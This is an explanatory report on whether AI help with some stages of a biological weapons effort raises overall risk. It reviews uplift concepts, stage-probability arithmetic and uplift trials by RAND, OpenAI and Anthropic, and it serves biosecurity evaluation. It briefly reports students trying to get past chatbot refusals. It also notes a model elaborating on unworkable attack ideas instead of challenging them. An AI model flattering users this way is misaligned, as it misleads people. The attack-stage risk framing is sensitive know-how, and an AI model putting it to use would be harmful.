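# AI help with biological weapons: does partial capability still raise the risk?

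## What is the concern about AI and biological weapons?

A biological weapon spreads disease-causing organisms or toxins to harm or kill people, animals or plants, according to *Biological weapons*, a reference page from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). The Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to develop, produce, acquire, transfer, stockpile or use such weapons, and was the first multilateral treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* reports that 189 states have joined it. The treaty binds governments, but much of the recent worry is about individuals and small groups, who might use new technology to obtain a weapon that once required a state programme.

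Some biological weapons can spread from person to person. An explosive does its damage where it goes off, and a toxin harms the people who come into contact with it, but a contagious disease passes from the first people infected to others far from the attack, including across borders. The AI company Anthropic gives this as its main reason for singling out biology among the many ways people might misuse its models, in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). The same essay describes the risk as low in probability and high in impact. The concern is that one successful attack could be very bad, so even a small rise in its likelihood would deserve attention.

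General-purpose chatbots can now give people with no scientific training answers about biology that used to require a specialist. Developers train the underlying models on enormous amounts of text, including scientific papers and textbooks, so the models learn virology and genetics among many other subjects. The answers come in plain language and are available at any hour. Such a system may still be much more helpful with some parts of a weapons effort than with others.

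### The stages of a weapons effort

Policy analysts divide a weapons effort into steps, mostly to see where a government could interrupt it. *Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024), a framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), separates the process into two main stages. The first is planning and design, when a person settles on an idea and gathers information. The second is physical execution, when the person obtains materials, does the laboratory work and releases the result, which may then spread. Nobody can fall ill during the first stage, because the work exists only on a screen or in a notebook. In real projects, steps repeat or come in a different order, and a failed experiment can send people back to planning.

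Discussions of AI usually work with a coarser division into three stages:

- **Acquisition** is getting hold of what the effort needs.
- **Synthesis**, or production, is the laboratory work of making the agent.
- **Release planning** is working out how to use it. Batalis files this under planning, since it consists of gathering information and involves no physical act.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI developers, uses nearly the same division. Its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes the shared concern as whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to "obtain, produce, or deploy" a biological threat.

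Batalis's distinction applies within these stages. Acquisition involves both desk research and dealings with the physical world, and production involves both reading and manual work. A chatbot helps most directly with the desk work.

### Uplift, and what to compare it with

This help is usually called *uplift*, meaning how much better people do at a task with AI than with the means they would otherwise use. For example, suppose 100 beginners each try to repair a car engine using a printed manual and whatever they can find online, and 20 succeed. Another 100 have the same resources plus an AI assistant, and 30 succeed. The uplift is ten percentage points, or a factor of 1.5.

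Now suppose the first group had had nothing, and only two had succeeded. Success would then be fifteen times higher with the assistant, but mostly because of the manual and the internet. Crediting the whole gain to the assistant would be a mistake, and it is easy to make the same one with biology, by treating a chatbot's answer to an alarming question as a new danger without asking how long the user would have needed to find it with a search engine. *AI and Biorisk*, Batalis's explainer on the tools of autumn 2023, starts from the point that people could already do biological harm without AI, and that much of the basic science is in school courses and online videos. So the comparison has to be with the internet, where a person without AI would look.

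Studies of uplift also differ in whether they report the change in success rate as a factor or as a difference, and the two can leave very different impressions. If the number of people who succeed rises from one in a hundred to four, the success rate has quadrupled. It has also risen by three percentage points, and 96 people still fail.

Even the internet is an unstable baseline, because search engines now write AI answers. When Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared beginners with and without AI in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, they had to tell the internet-only group to turn off AI search summaries. If developers compare each new model with whatever is available at its release, and what is available keeps improving, every model can seem like a small step while the total help available grows large. The Frontier Model Forum describes this as a shifting goalpost.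 Some developers therefore compare their models with the resources of a fixed year, such as 2021 or 2023, but each year that baseline becomes less like what a real person could use. The Forum regards the right baseline as an open question.

### Novices and tacit knowledge

Most of the concern is about uplift to a *novice*, a person with little or no laboratory experience. Each study sets its own limit on how much experience a novice can have. Zhang and colleagues recruited people who described themselves as novices in biology. Some had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, and others had technical training and could write computer code. Anthropic is concerned about people with a basic background in science or engineering, so a result for Zhang's participants may not apply to the people Anthropic has in mind, or the reverse.

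A novice lacks both information, which a chatbot can supply, and *tacit knowledge*, which is know-how gained by practice that is hard to put into words. For example, a mechanic can feel when a bolt is tight enough, but a manual can't fully convey that feeling. Similarly, an experienced laboratory worker can judge from small visual cues whether a step is going well.

How much of this tacit knowledge an AI system could pass on depends on the type. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, separates the muscle memory of handling an instrument, which a chatbot can hardly teach, from the unwritten adjustments that an expert makes and could explain if asked. An assistant might well learn to supply those adjustments. It might also supply what Sandbrink calls communal knowledge, which spans several specialities and normally takes a team. AI may therefore overcome some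 tacit-knowledge barriers and not others, and much of the later disagreement is about which type matters most in practice.

*Partial capability* is an AI system's ability to help with some stages of a task but not all. In car repair, for example, a system with partial capability might diagnose an engine fault and find the right part, but be of little use to someone fitting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), which surveys AI's capabilities and risks, cites evaluations in its October update in which general-purpose AI helped more with some stages of biological weapons development than with others.

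### Chatbots and biological design tools

In this debate, "AI" refers to two different kinds of software. One is the general chatbot, which is built on a *large language model* (LLM), a system trained mainly on text. The other is the *biological design tool*, a specialised program trained on biological data such as protein structures or genetic sequences. Researchers use design tools to predict how a molecule will behave or to design new molecules for medicines.

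Sandbrink, writing at Oxford in June 2023, argued that chatbots give more people access to existing capabilities, while design tools increase the worst harm a skilled group could cause. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), which reports on a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 experts in Washington, describes the same two effects.

Partial help for novices comes mainly from chatbots and *agents*, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks by operating other software. Design tools matter less here because they are hard to use. According to Batalis's explainer, a user needs scientific and programming knowledge to choose a tool, set it up and judge its output, and must then make the design in a laboratory. Batalis thought novices were unlikely to manage this, but noted that a chatbot might one day translate a plain request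 into instructions for the right tool and the results back into plain language. Chatbots' ability to do this was immature in 2023. Agents do it much more readily, so the line between language models and design tools is less firm than it was, though there is still a difference between widening access to biological weapons and increasing the maximum harm they could cause.

### How the worry arose

The concern took its present form within a few weeks in 2023. In June, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described a class exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Students without scientific training had an hour to find out whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic, and they obtained suggestions about several stages of the process. The paper concluded that language models would make the most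 dangerous agents widely accessible once scientists had credibly identified them. An hour-long exercise was limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. Sandbrink pointed out that no second group of students had looked for the same things on the internet, so the exercise could not show uplift, meaning help beyond what the students could have found without chatbots. Sandbrink asked for studies that made this comparison.

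In July 2023, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the United States Senate about six months of work with biosecurity experts on whether AI could fill in the difficult steps that textbooks and search engines leave out. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) is an early statement of partial capability. It reported that the systems of the day could fill in some of the steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Amodei also warned that, on a straightforward extrapolation, there was a substantial risk that AI would be able to supply all the missing pieces in two to three years, unless developers put safeguards in place. That period ended in the summer of 2026. Senators from both parties were alarmed, as Reuters reported in *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023). The testimony deliberately gave only an outline of the findings,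 so outsiders could check little of it.

In September 2023, AI companies began to address the concern in safety frameworks, documents that set out which model abilities would call for extra protection. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to produce one, and four more joined them later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found twelve published frameworks as of December 2025. Eleven cover biological weapons or a wider class of threats that includes them. The exception is Cohere's, which deals with matters such as malware and discriminatory outputs.

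Nearly all these makers of general-purpose AI focus on biology, mainly because the harm could be so severe. Anthropic adds that advances elsewhere in biotechnology have made equipment and materials cheaper and easier to get, so a lack of knowledge is now a larger part of what stops people. When the company released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it switched on stricter protections because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop biological weapons, although it had not established that the model was dangerous.

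Many researchers thought the evidence did not justify the level of alarm. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the published work on chatbots and biological tools and judged it to be early-stage and often speculative. The evidence also goes out of date quickly. One participant in the Washington meeting said that the research shaping policy in 2025 was published in 2024 and tested models built in 2022. A reassuring result can be obsolete by the time anyone acts on it, while an alarming test score may be a poor guide to what happens in a laboratory. The Federation of American Scientists therefore warned policymakers against overconfidence in either direction.

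### The question in dispute

Hardly anyone now denies that chatbots can help with some stages of a biological attack, but people disagree about whether this raises the danger if AI is still poor at other stages. One view is that better help with reading and planning only gets novices sooner to the stages where they would fail anyway. An attack needs every stage to succeed, and past weapons programmes with trained scientists and ample money still failed for lack of laboratory skill and coordination. The opposing view is that an attempt can fail at any stage, so making any one of them easier lets more attempts through to the next. Sandbrink and Batalis both also raise the possibility that the mere belief that barriers have fallen may prompt attempts that would not otherwise have happened.

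## Does help with one stage raise the risk of the whole?

The view that partial help is dangerous rests on a short piece of arithmetic. Suppose a project has three stages and a person must get through all of them. Write p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the chance of success at each. If the stages are *independent*, meaning that how someone fares at one has no bearing on how they fare at the others, the chance P of completing the whole project is

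P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃

Suppose AI multiplies one of those chances by k and leaves the other two unchanged. P is then also multiplied by k. For example, tripling the chance of success at any one stage triples the overall chance of success, even though the person gets no help with the other stages.

The numbers in this example are imaginary and are not estimates of anything in biology. In this example, a person has a 50% chance of completing stage 1, a 10% chance at stage 2 and a 20% chance at stage 3. The chance of completing all three is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01, or 1%. If AI raises the chance at stage 2 from 10% to 30%, the chance of completing all three rises to 3%.

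In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who start without AI, 500 get through stage 1, 50 get through stage 2 and 10 finish. With AI, 150 get through stage 2. Of the 100 extra people, 80 fail at stage 3 and 20 finish, so the total who finish triples to 30 even though most of those who get further because of AI still fail. These numbers could fit both the claim that novices will only fail at a later stage and the claim that the danger has tripled.

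*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti 2025), a study from the AI policy organisation GovAI, reports on interviews with biology and biosecurity experts, many of whom think of the barriers in roughly this way. They saw no single technical step that stops every attempt, and none whose removal would make every attempt succeed. They compared the barriers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with its own holes. Removing one slice can raise the risk, and removing several multiplies the effect. In the imaginary project, doubling the chance of success at each of the three stages raises P from 1% to 8%.

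Righetti adds that removing one layer matters less when the other layers are strong. This is true of the absolute increase in risk, but not of the factor by which the risk is multiplied. Suppose the chance of success at stage 3 were 0.2%, a hundredth of the earlier figure. The same help at stage 2 would still triple P, but only from 0.01% to 0.03%. Two people can therefore agree that AI has tripled the chance of success and still disagree about whether to worry, because one thinks the chance was 1% to begin with and the other thinks it was 0.01%.

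### Ceilings and bottlenecks

Because no probability can exceed 1, help with a stage can multiply P by at most 1 divided by the existing chance of success at that stage. In the example, that limit is 2 for stage 1, where people already succeed half the time, 10 for stage 2 and 5 for stage 3. If AI made success at stage 1 certain, P would rise from 1% to 2%. Raising the chance at stage 2 from 10% to only 30% would increase P more, to 3%.

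| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 50% | 10% | 20% | 1% |
| AI makes stage 1 certain | 100% | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| AI triples the chance at stage 2 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 3% |
| AI makes stage 3 certain | 50% | 10% | 100% | 5% |
| AI doubles the chance at every stage | 100% | 20% | 40% | 8% |

Stage 2 is the *bottleneck*, the stage with the highest failure rate among people who reach it. Of the 1,000 people working without AI, 500 stop at stage 1 and 450 stop at stage 2. More people stop at stage 1 only because more people attempt it, and its failure rate is 50%, compared with 90% at stage 2. In Sandberg and Nelson's *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), a mathematical model of biological attacks, the most difficult step is also the main limit on what people can do.

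The ceiling matters especially for chatbots, because information that is plentiful in their training text is often information people could have found without them. If people already had an 80% chance of completing some desk-bound stage through ordinary searching, a perfect assistant could multiply that chance by only 1.25. An AI system's own test scores don't show how much room for improvement is left, because they don't measure how well people do without it.

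Average scores are a poor guide too. Economists use the term "O-ring production" for work in which one bad part ruins the whole, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study jobs of this kind, in which the qualities of the tasks multiply. They argue that the effect of automation on these jobs depends on where the bottlenecks are, and that the usual indices of exposure to automation, which add up task-by-task scores, overstate how many workers AI will displace from them.

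The same arithmetic applies to a weapons effort. Adding 20 percentage points to stage 1 of the imaginary project raises the overall chance of success from 1% to 1.4% (0.7 × 0.1 × 0.2), while adding them to stage 2 raises it to 3%. The average across the three stages is the same either way. An AI system's average score over a broad set of biology questions is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the whole effort.

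### When one stage is out of reach

If the chance of success at any stage is zero, P is zero, and help at other stages changes nothing. A better plan does not make a person more dangerous if they have no ability to carry it out. The sceptics' case rests on this arithmetic. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) accept a softer version of it in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, a proposal for common danger limits across AI companies. They reason that even very large gains at the stages that depend on information may not raise the overall chance by much while success at the physical stages remains very unlikely.

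Help with one stage adds no risk if the chance of success at the hard stage is exactly zero, but it does if that chance is merely very small. If the chance is one in a thousand, doubling the chance of success at another stage still doubles the overall chance. Whether the resulting small chance is acceptable depends on how severe the harm could be. Experts who say that beginners "can't" do a certain kind of laboratory work could mean that success is impossible or only that it is very unlikely.

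A small chance of success is hard to distinguish from zero in an experiment. If each person has a 1% chance of succeeding at a task, and 100 people try it once, there is a 37% chance that all of them fail (0.99¹⁰⁰). A trial in which 50 people try and nobody succeeds can rule out a high success rate, but it is still compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with a true chance of nearly 6%.

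A stage can also look harder than it is because an analyst has considered only one way through it. Anterola and colleagues point out that where people can choose between several routes, they need only one of them to work. With two independent routes whose chances are a and b, the chance of getting through the stage is

1 − (1 − a) × (1 − b)

If a stage can be completed by either of two independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance of completing it is 19%. An analyst who entered 10% for the stage would understate the chance of the whole by almost half. But having a second route also weakens the effect of AI help with the first. If AI triples the first route's chance to 30%, the chance of completing the stage rises from 19% to 37%, slightly less than double. Experts disagree about how far real weapons efforts offer such alternatives, and Anterola and colleagues leave the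 question open.

### Who gets the help

All the calculations so far have treated people as interchangeable. Real people differ, and the average then hides what matters.

In a hypothetical group of 100 people, each wants to complete a project that requires both planning and laboratory work. One person has an 80% chance of succeeding at the planning and a 50% chance of succeeding at the laboratory work. The other 99 have a 20% chance at the planning and can't do the laboratory work at all. If AI raises the 99 to 80% at planning, the average planning success rate rises from 20.6% to 80%. The expected number of completed projects stays at 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, because the 99 still can't do the laboratory work.

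An analyst who knew only the averages would wrongly conclude that AI had raised the risk fourfold. One person in 100 has a 50% chance of succeeding at the laboratory work, so the average chance is 0.5%. Multiplying the averages gives about 0.1 expected successes before AI and 0.4 after it, although the risk did not rise. The first figure is too low because the one person who could do the laboratory work was also the best planner, which the averages don't show.

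A trial that measures average planning success can just as easily understate the added risk. Suppose the 99 people without laboratory skill already have an 80% chance of planning successfully, while the one person with that skill has a 20% chance, which AI raises to 80%. Average planning success across all 100 people rises only from 79.4% to 80%, a change almost any trial would miss, but the expected number of completed projects quadruples from 0.1 to 0.4.

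*Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) models the general version of this problem for ordinary jobs. Each worker in the model has a skill level at each of two tasks and lets a machine take over a task only if the machine is better at it. Who gains depends on whether people who are good at one task tend to be good at the other, and on how capable the machine is compared with each worker.

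When people who are better at one task also tend to be better at the other, a moderately capable AI helps the weaker workers first, because the stronger ones have no use for it. Once the AI surpasses the stronger workers too, each further improvement helps them more, because they are also better at the remaining task. In the first example above, an assistant that plans with 80% success doesn't help the able person. An assistant that plans perfectly would raise the expected number of successes from 0.4 to 0.5, and all of that gain would come from the able person. So a finding that AI mainly helps the weakest people may not hold for the next model.

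In the studies that Benzell and Myers review, the correlation between cognitive and manual skills across large populations is between −0.4 and 0.1. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the same people are best at both, and −1 that the best at one are the worst at the other.) This suggests that people with strong manual skills and weak cognitive skills are fairly common. But "manual skills" is a very broad category, and people usually learn laboratory techniques as part of a scientific education that also teaches them to read papers and plan experiments. Planning and practical skill therefore probably go together more among people with laboratory training than in the population at large. The case that quadruples the danger requires someone who has the practical skill but lacks something else that AI can supply, and population averages can't show how many such people there are.

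### When the stages affect one another

The probabilities of the stages can be multiplied even if the stages aren't independent. As Anterola and colleagues explain, the product is exact if p₂ is the chance of getting through stage 2 for people who have got through stage 1, and p₃ is the chance of getting through stage 3 for people who have got through both. This is the chain rule of probability. Independence matters for a different step in the argument, where AI changes one probability and the others stay the same.

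When help lets weaker people through an early stage, the success rate at later stages tends to drop. In the first example with 100 people, about 21 would be expected to make a good plan before AI, and about 2% of those plans succeeded. After AI, 80 people make a good plan, and 0.5% of those plans succeed. The number of good plans rose almost fourfold, but the chance of carrying one out fell almost fourfold because the newcomers had no laboratory skill.

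Other links between stages increase the risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, observes that most current risk models treat their quantities as independent and that this assumption is "rarely justified". AI abilities tend to improve together, so a system that is good at one step of a cyberattack is probably good at the next. The same may well hold for the parts of a biological project that are done at a desk. If a new model doubles the chance of success at stage 1 and also raises the chance at stage 2 by half, P triples. An analyst who counted only the help with stage 1 would expect P to double.

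Modellers have a practical reason for assuming independence anyway. A model with five quantities has ten pairs that might be related, and a model with ten has forty-five. Estimates of that many relationships would often be guesses, and Jackson and colleagues warn that including them can add more uncertainty than it removes. They see this as a reason to keep models small.

The formula counts each stage as a success or a failure and ignores how well a person completes it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a set of risk models for attacks on computer systems, describes this as a strong assumption, since a partial success at one step can lower the chances at a later one. It also notes that if modellers put the chance of completing an early step at the ceiling of 100%, they leave no room for AI to improve it. Better preparation could still make a later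 step easier, so modellers have to count that gain at the later step. A stage at its ceiling is therefore less reassuring than the table above suggests.

The order of the stages may also matter. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026) analyse production as a sequence of dependent steps and find that the gains from AI depend both on how many steps suit it and on how those steps cluster. AI can carry out a whole run of adjacent steps, including some that a person would do better, but a person has to take over repeatedly if the steps that suit AI are scattered. The paper is about firms' costs, so this is only an analogy. But a biological project alternates between desk work and physical work, which would limit how many steps an AI agent could complete before a person had to take over.

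Experts can estimate the chance that a whole attack would work, which avoids multiplying uncertain numbers for each stage. In a trial led by Amazon, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues had experts make this estimate for written attack plans and also grade each stage (*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, 2026). CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. An estimate for the whole chain can account for links between stages, but it is still a guess about an attack nobody carried out. Under the team's rule, a large enough improvement at a single stage could be enough to count as what they call material uplift, so they treated partial help as important in its own right.

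Some critics stress integration, the work of making a project's separate stages, skills and people fit together. They can add it to the formula as another factor, and if that factor is tiny, it keeps the product low, as any other bottleneck would.

### More people, more tries and wrong advice

P is the chance that one attempt succeeds. The danger to the public also depends on how many attempts people make and how much harm a success would do. Anterola and colleagues write expected harm as the product of these three quantities:

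expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

If the number of attempts doubles and the chance of success stays the same, the expected harm doubles. The number of attempts has no fixed maximum, whereas the chance of success cannot exceed 1. The cybersecurity models that Jackson and colleagues describe split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each attacker makes, and AI could raise both.

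More people may attempt an attack if they believe it has become easier, a concern raised early in the debate. Batalis argues that if people are less likely to try when they expect to fail or get caught, governments can deter them by showing that they are good at detecting outbreaks and tracing their source. Because the decision to try depends on what people believe, an AI system that sounds more useful than it is could still increase the number of attempts.

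Righetti includes this effect in a risk model, with different rates for different groups. In the scenario where AI gives strong help, the share of science and engineering graduates who would try each year rises from about 0.03 to 0.06 per million, and the share of people without such a degree rises from 0.01 to 0.02 per million. The share of biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience stays at 0.3 per million. These figures are Righetti's own estimates, and very little data exists to support any estimate of this kind.

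How much the extra attempts add to the risk depends on how likely the people making them are to succeed. If ten people with a 5% chance each make an attempt, the expected number of successes is 0.5. If 90 more people join them but have no chance of getting past the bottleneck, the expected number stays at 0.5. If the 90 newcomers each have a 1% chance of success, it rises to 1.4, and most of the risk comes from people who are individually very unlikely to succeed.

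**More tries.** AI can also save time at one stage that a person then spends on another. Gans and Goldfarb make this the central mechanism of their model: when a machine takes over some tasks, the worker puts the freed hours into the tasks that remain, and does them better. For a project with a bottleneck, the freed hours could pay for repeated tries. If each try has an independent chance p, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is

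1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose each try at stage 2 of the three-stage project has a 10% chance of success, and AI saves enough time at stage 1 for a person to make six tries instead of three. The chance of getting through stage 2 rises from 27% to 47%, so the chance of completing the whole project, P, rises from 0.5 × 0.27 × 0.2 = 2.7% to 0.5 × 0.47 × 0.2 = 4.7%. P is about 1.7 times what it was, even though AI gave no advice about the bottleneck and did not raise the chance of success at stage 1. This is a serious problem for the claim that help with the easy stages doesn't raise the overall risk.

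The calculation depends on the tries being independent, and for a skilled task they may not be. A 10% success rate could mean that everyone succeeds one time in ten, or that one person in ten knows how to do the task and always succeeds while the other nine always fail. In the second case, six tries give the same 10% chance of success as one. The reality is usually between these two cases, and people may also learn from their failures, which would make later tries more likely to succeed. Saving time also doesn't help if money or materials run out first.

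The argument so far assumes that AI improves a person's chances, but an AI system can also give confident, wrong answers that a novice is badly placed to notice. Suppose AI raises the chance at stage 1 from 50% to 80%, but its poor advice at stage 2 cuts the chance there from 10% to 5%. P then falls from 1% to 0.8%, so the person would have done better without AI. Benzell and Myers cite workplace experiments in which people did worse with AI than without it, and take this as a sign that the users had mistaken beliefs about what it could do. Their own model leaves out the possibility that AI makes people do worse, because its workers always know when the machine is better than they are. The public can't easily rely on wrong advice for protection, since developers are working to make their systems more accurate for everyone.

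### When partial help matters

Partial help raises the risk most when it reaches someone who often failed at the stage AI improves but has a real chance of succeeding at every other stage. Someone with practical skill but no workable plan fits this description, while someone who lacks both does not, however much their planning improves. The same applies to the indirect effects. Extra attempts raise the risk only if the people making them can sometimes get past the bottleneck, and extra time raises it only if further tries at the bottleneck might succeed.

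Help with one stage raises the overall risk much less when the people who get it cannot complete another necessary stage by any route, or when they were already good at the stage it covers. Bad advice at the bottleneck can cancel a gain made elsewhere.

Help that doesn't raise the risk today can still raise it later. Suppose that stage 2 is impossible, and that AI has already raised stage 1 to 100% and stage 3 to 40%. P is still zero. If a later advance raises stage 2 to 10%, P rises to 4%, compared with 1% without the earlier help. The advance could come from a different AI system or from something other than AI. Anterola and colleagues therefore treat the reassurance that bottlenecks provide as "a monitored, time-limited assumption rather than a standing fact".

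## Does AI help people plan acquisition and release?

Researchers can study the desk work in acquisition and release planning without anyone handling anything dangerous. In a *planning trial*, people write all or part of a plan for a hypothetical attack, with or without AI, and experts grade the result. The few public trials, most of them small, suggest that AI added little to planning in 2023 and considerably more by 2025, but no participant wrote a complete plan that the graders thought would work.

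### The first trials

In summer 2023 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran the first trial to compare a chatbot with the internet alone. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, formed twelve main teams of three people. A typical team had a strategist, someone with relevant experience in biology and someone who knew language models. Each team played a malicious group in one of four scenarios and had seven weeks to write an attack plan, with up to 80 hours of work per person. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two each had the internet and one of two chatbots, labelled A and B in the study.

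Four biology experts scored each plan for biological feasibility and four security experts scored it for operational feasibility, both on a scale from 1 to 9. Mouton and colleagues combined the two scores by multiplying them and taking the square root. Like multiplying the probabilities of the stages, this gives a low result if either part is weak. For example, one team with chatbot A got 4.5 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, so its combined score was 2.4, compared with an ordinary average of about 2.9.

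Plans from teams with a chatbot scored 3.30 on average, and plans from teams without one scored 3.52. If chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time. No plan reached 7, the lowest score that counted as satisfactory. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the chatbots of the time.

The trial was too small to support such a firm conclusion. The researchers estimated that it could not detect a difference smaller than about one point, and that detecting one of 0.22 would have taken ten times as many teams. Differences between teams were also much larger than any effect of the chatbots. In one scenario, the three teams that used chatbot B, including two that the researchers added to the main twelve, scored 1.25, 3.24 and 5.24. The lowest-scoring team knew little about biology or language models. The highest-scoring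 team, which also had the highest score in the whole trial, was very experienced with language models but had no background in biology or operations. It seems to have done well mainly because its members read the scientific literature carefully, not because of the chatbot. Fewer people graded its plan, and they skipped the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

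Chatbot A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the internet. The result therefore applies to the products publicly available in 2023 with their safeguards on, and provides little evidence of what the underlying models could have done without them.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial of GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. The organisers randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use both the internet and GPT-4. Participants worked alone for up to five hours on five tasks, which covered ideation, acquisition, two parts of production, and release. Each task concerned a different process and a different agent, so that nobody's answers would add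 up to a usable plan. Outside experts graded the answers without knowing which participants had used GPT-4.

On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. For completeness, the gains were 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students. The trial can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the safeguards, because the two groups used different versions of the chatbot. The experts had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly. The students had the standard version, and some of them spent much of their time trying to get past its refusals.

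None of the gains was statistically significant, partly because of how OpenAI tested them. The more comparisons researchers make, the more likely it is that at least one will look significant by luck. With ten independent comparisons and no real effect, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes the usual 5% test. OpenAI corrected for this by setting a stricter standard for each comparison. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed out that the results would have been significant without the correction. OpenAI acknowledges this for the experts' overall accuracy. It also argues that the usual standards suit this kind of research poorly, because they are designed mainly to prevent false alarms, and missing a real danger could do much more harm.

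The gains may also have been small because people without AI did fairly well. OpenAI found that relevant information was easier to get online than it had expected, which left less for a chatbot to add. Some participants with access to GPT-4 never used it, which would make the measured gain smaller than the gain for people who did.

### Anthropic's acquisition trial

The next major result came in 2025, from a test of better models that did not refuse requests. Anthropic reported it in the *system card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. A system card describes a new model and its developer's safety tests. Groups of 8 to 10 contractors, whom the card describes as novices, had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources. The others could also use one of the Claude models with its safeguards removed. The consultancy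 Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric, a list of points a good plan should contain.

The internet-only group scored 25% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic reports the two Claude groups' scores as 1.70 and 2.53 times the internet-only score. Anthropic later added that people with Claude 4 models, particularly Opus 4, made substantially fewer critical failures than the internet-only group, although everyone in the trial made some.

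The figure of 2.53 is uncertain because Anthropic gives the internet-only average as 25% plus or minus 13 points. If the true average for people with only the internet were 20%, the same Opus 4 score would be a gain of 3.2 times, and if it were 30%, the gain would be 2.1 times. These gains fall on either side of 2.8 times, the largest gain that Anthropic's analysis treated as an acceptable risk. The measured gain was below that limit, but close enough that the company released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards.

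Anthropic also said in its analysis that a gain of five times or more would create significant additional risk. The trial could not have shown a gain that large, because the internet-only group scored 25% and even a perfect score would have been a gain of only four times. If the internet-only group had scored 10%, the same Opus 4 plans would have counted as a gain of more than six times.

Anthropic presents its result as an update to the RAND trial and attributes the change to better models. Better models probably explain much of it, since Opus 4 also did better than Sonnet 4 and the older Sonnet 3.7 in Anthropic's own tests. But the two trials also differed in other ways. RAND's teams had seven weeks and used chatbots that often refused to answer, while Anthropic's contractors had two days and used models that didn't. A short deadline may favour AI, because people with only the internet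 have less time to catch up by reading. In a later RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) are much more worried. They argue that flawed safety assessments may be creating a false sense of security, but they don't report a new trial.

Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also questioned the models directly over three days. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in some parts of the process but still made critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding.

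The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compares seven AI developers and lists a human uplift trial only for Anthropic. It lists none for OpenAI, whose published trial tested a model from 2023.

### Trials in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic published two more trials in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The participants in both were biologists with doctorates but no expertise in weapons or biodefence, so the results don't show what novices could do.

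The first trial concerned laboratory production. Participants had 16 hours over three days to write a protocol for a difficult virology procedure that scientists had already published. Six people had only the internet, ten also had Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview without safeguards. The rubric listed 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Protocols from the Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the Opus 4.6 group. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than the internet-only group. The best protocol still had two critical failures, and all but two participants had at least four.

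Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write protocols on its own, with extra software tools but no biologist, and these averaged 4.0 critical failures in five runs. A person with a doctorate in biology therefore added little or nothing to what the AI system could do by itself. Results from small trials can mislead, however. In the same card, an earlier group with the older Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than the group with the newer Opus 4.6. This may not mean that Opus 4.5 was the better model, because the earlier group could spread its 16 hours over four days, and with about ten people in each group, a few strong or weak participants could account for the difference.

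In the second trial, ten biologists had up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to write a detailed plan for a catastrophic biological agent. The card describes no internet-only group. Outside experts instead judged how much the model had helped with each plan and whether the plan was likely to succeed. They found no plan that was both highly dependent on the model's help and likely to work, and they saw no clear improvement over earlier models. Several experts noticed that when a participant proposed an unworkable idea, the model elaborated on it instead of challenging it.

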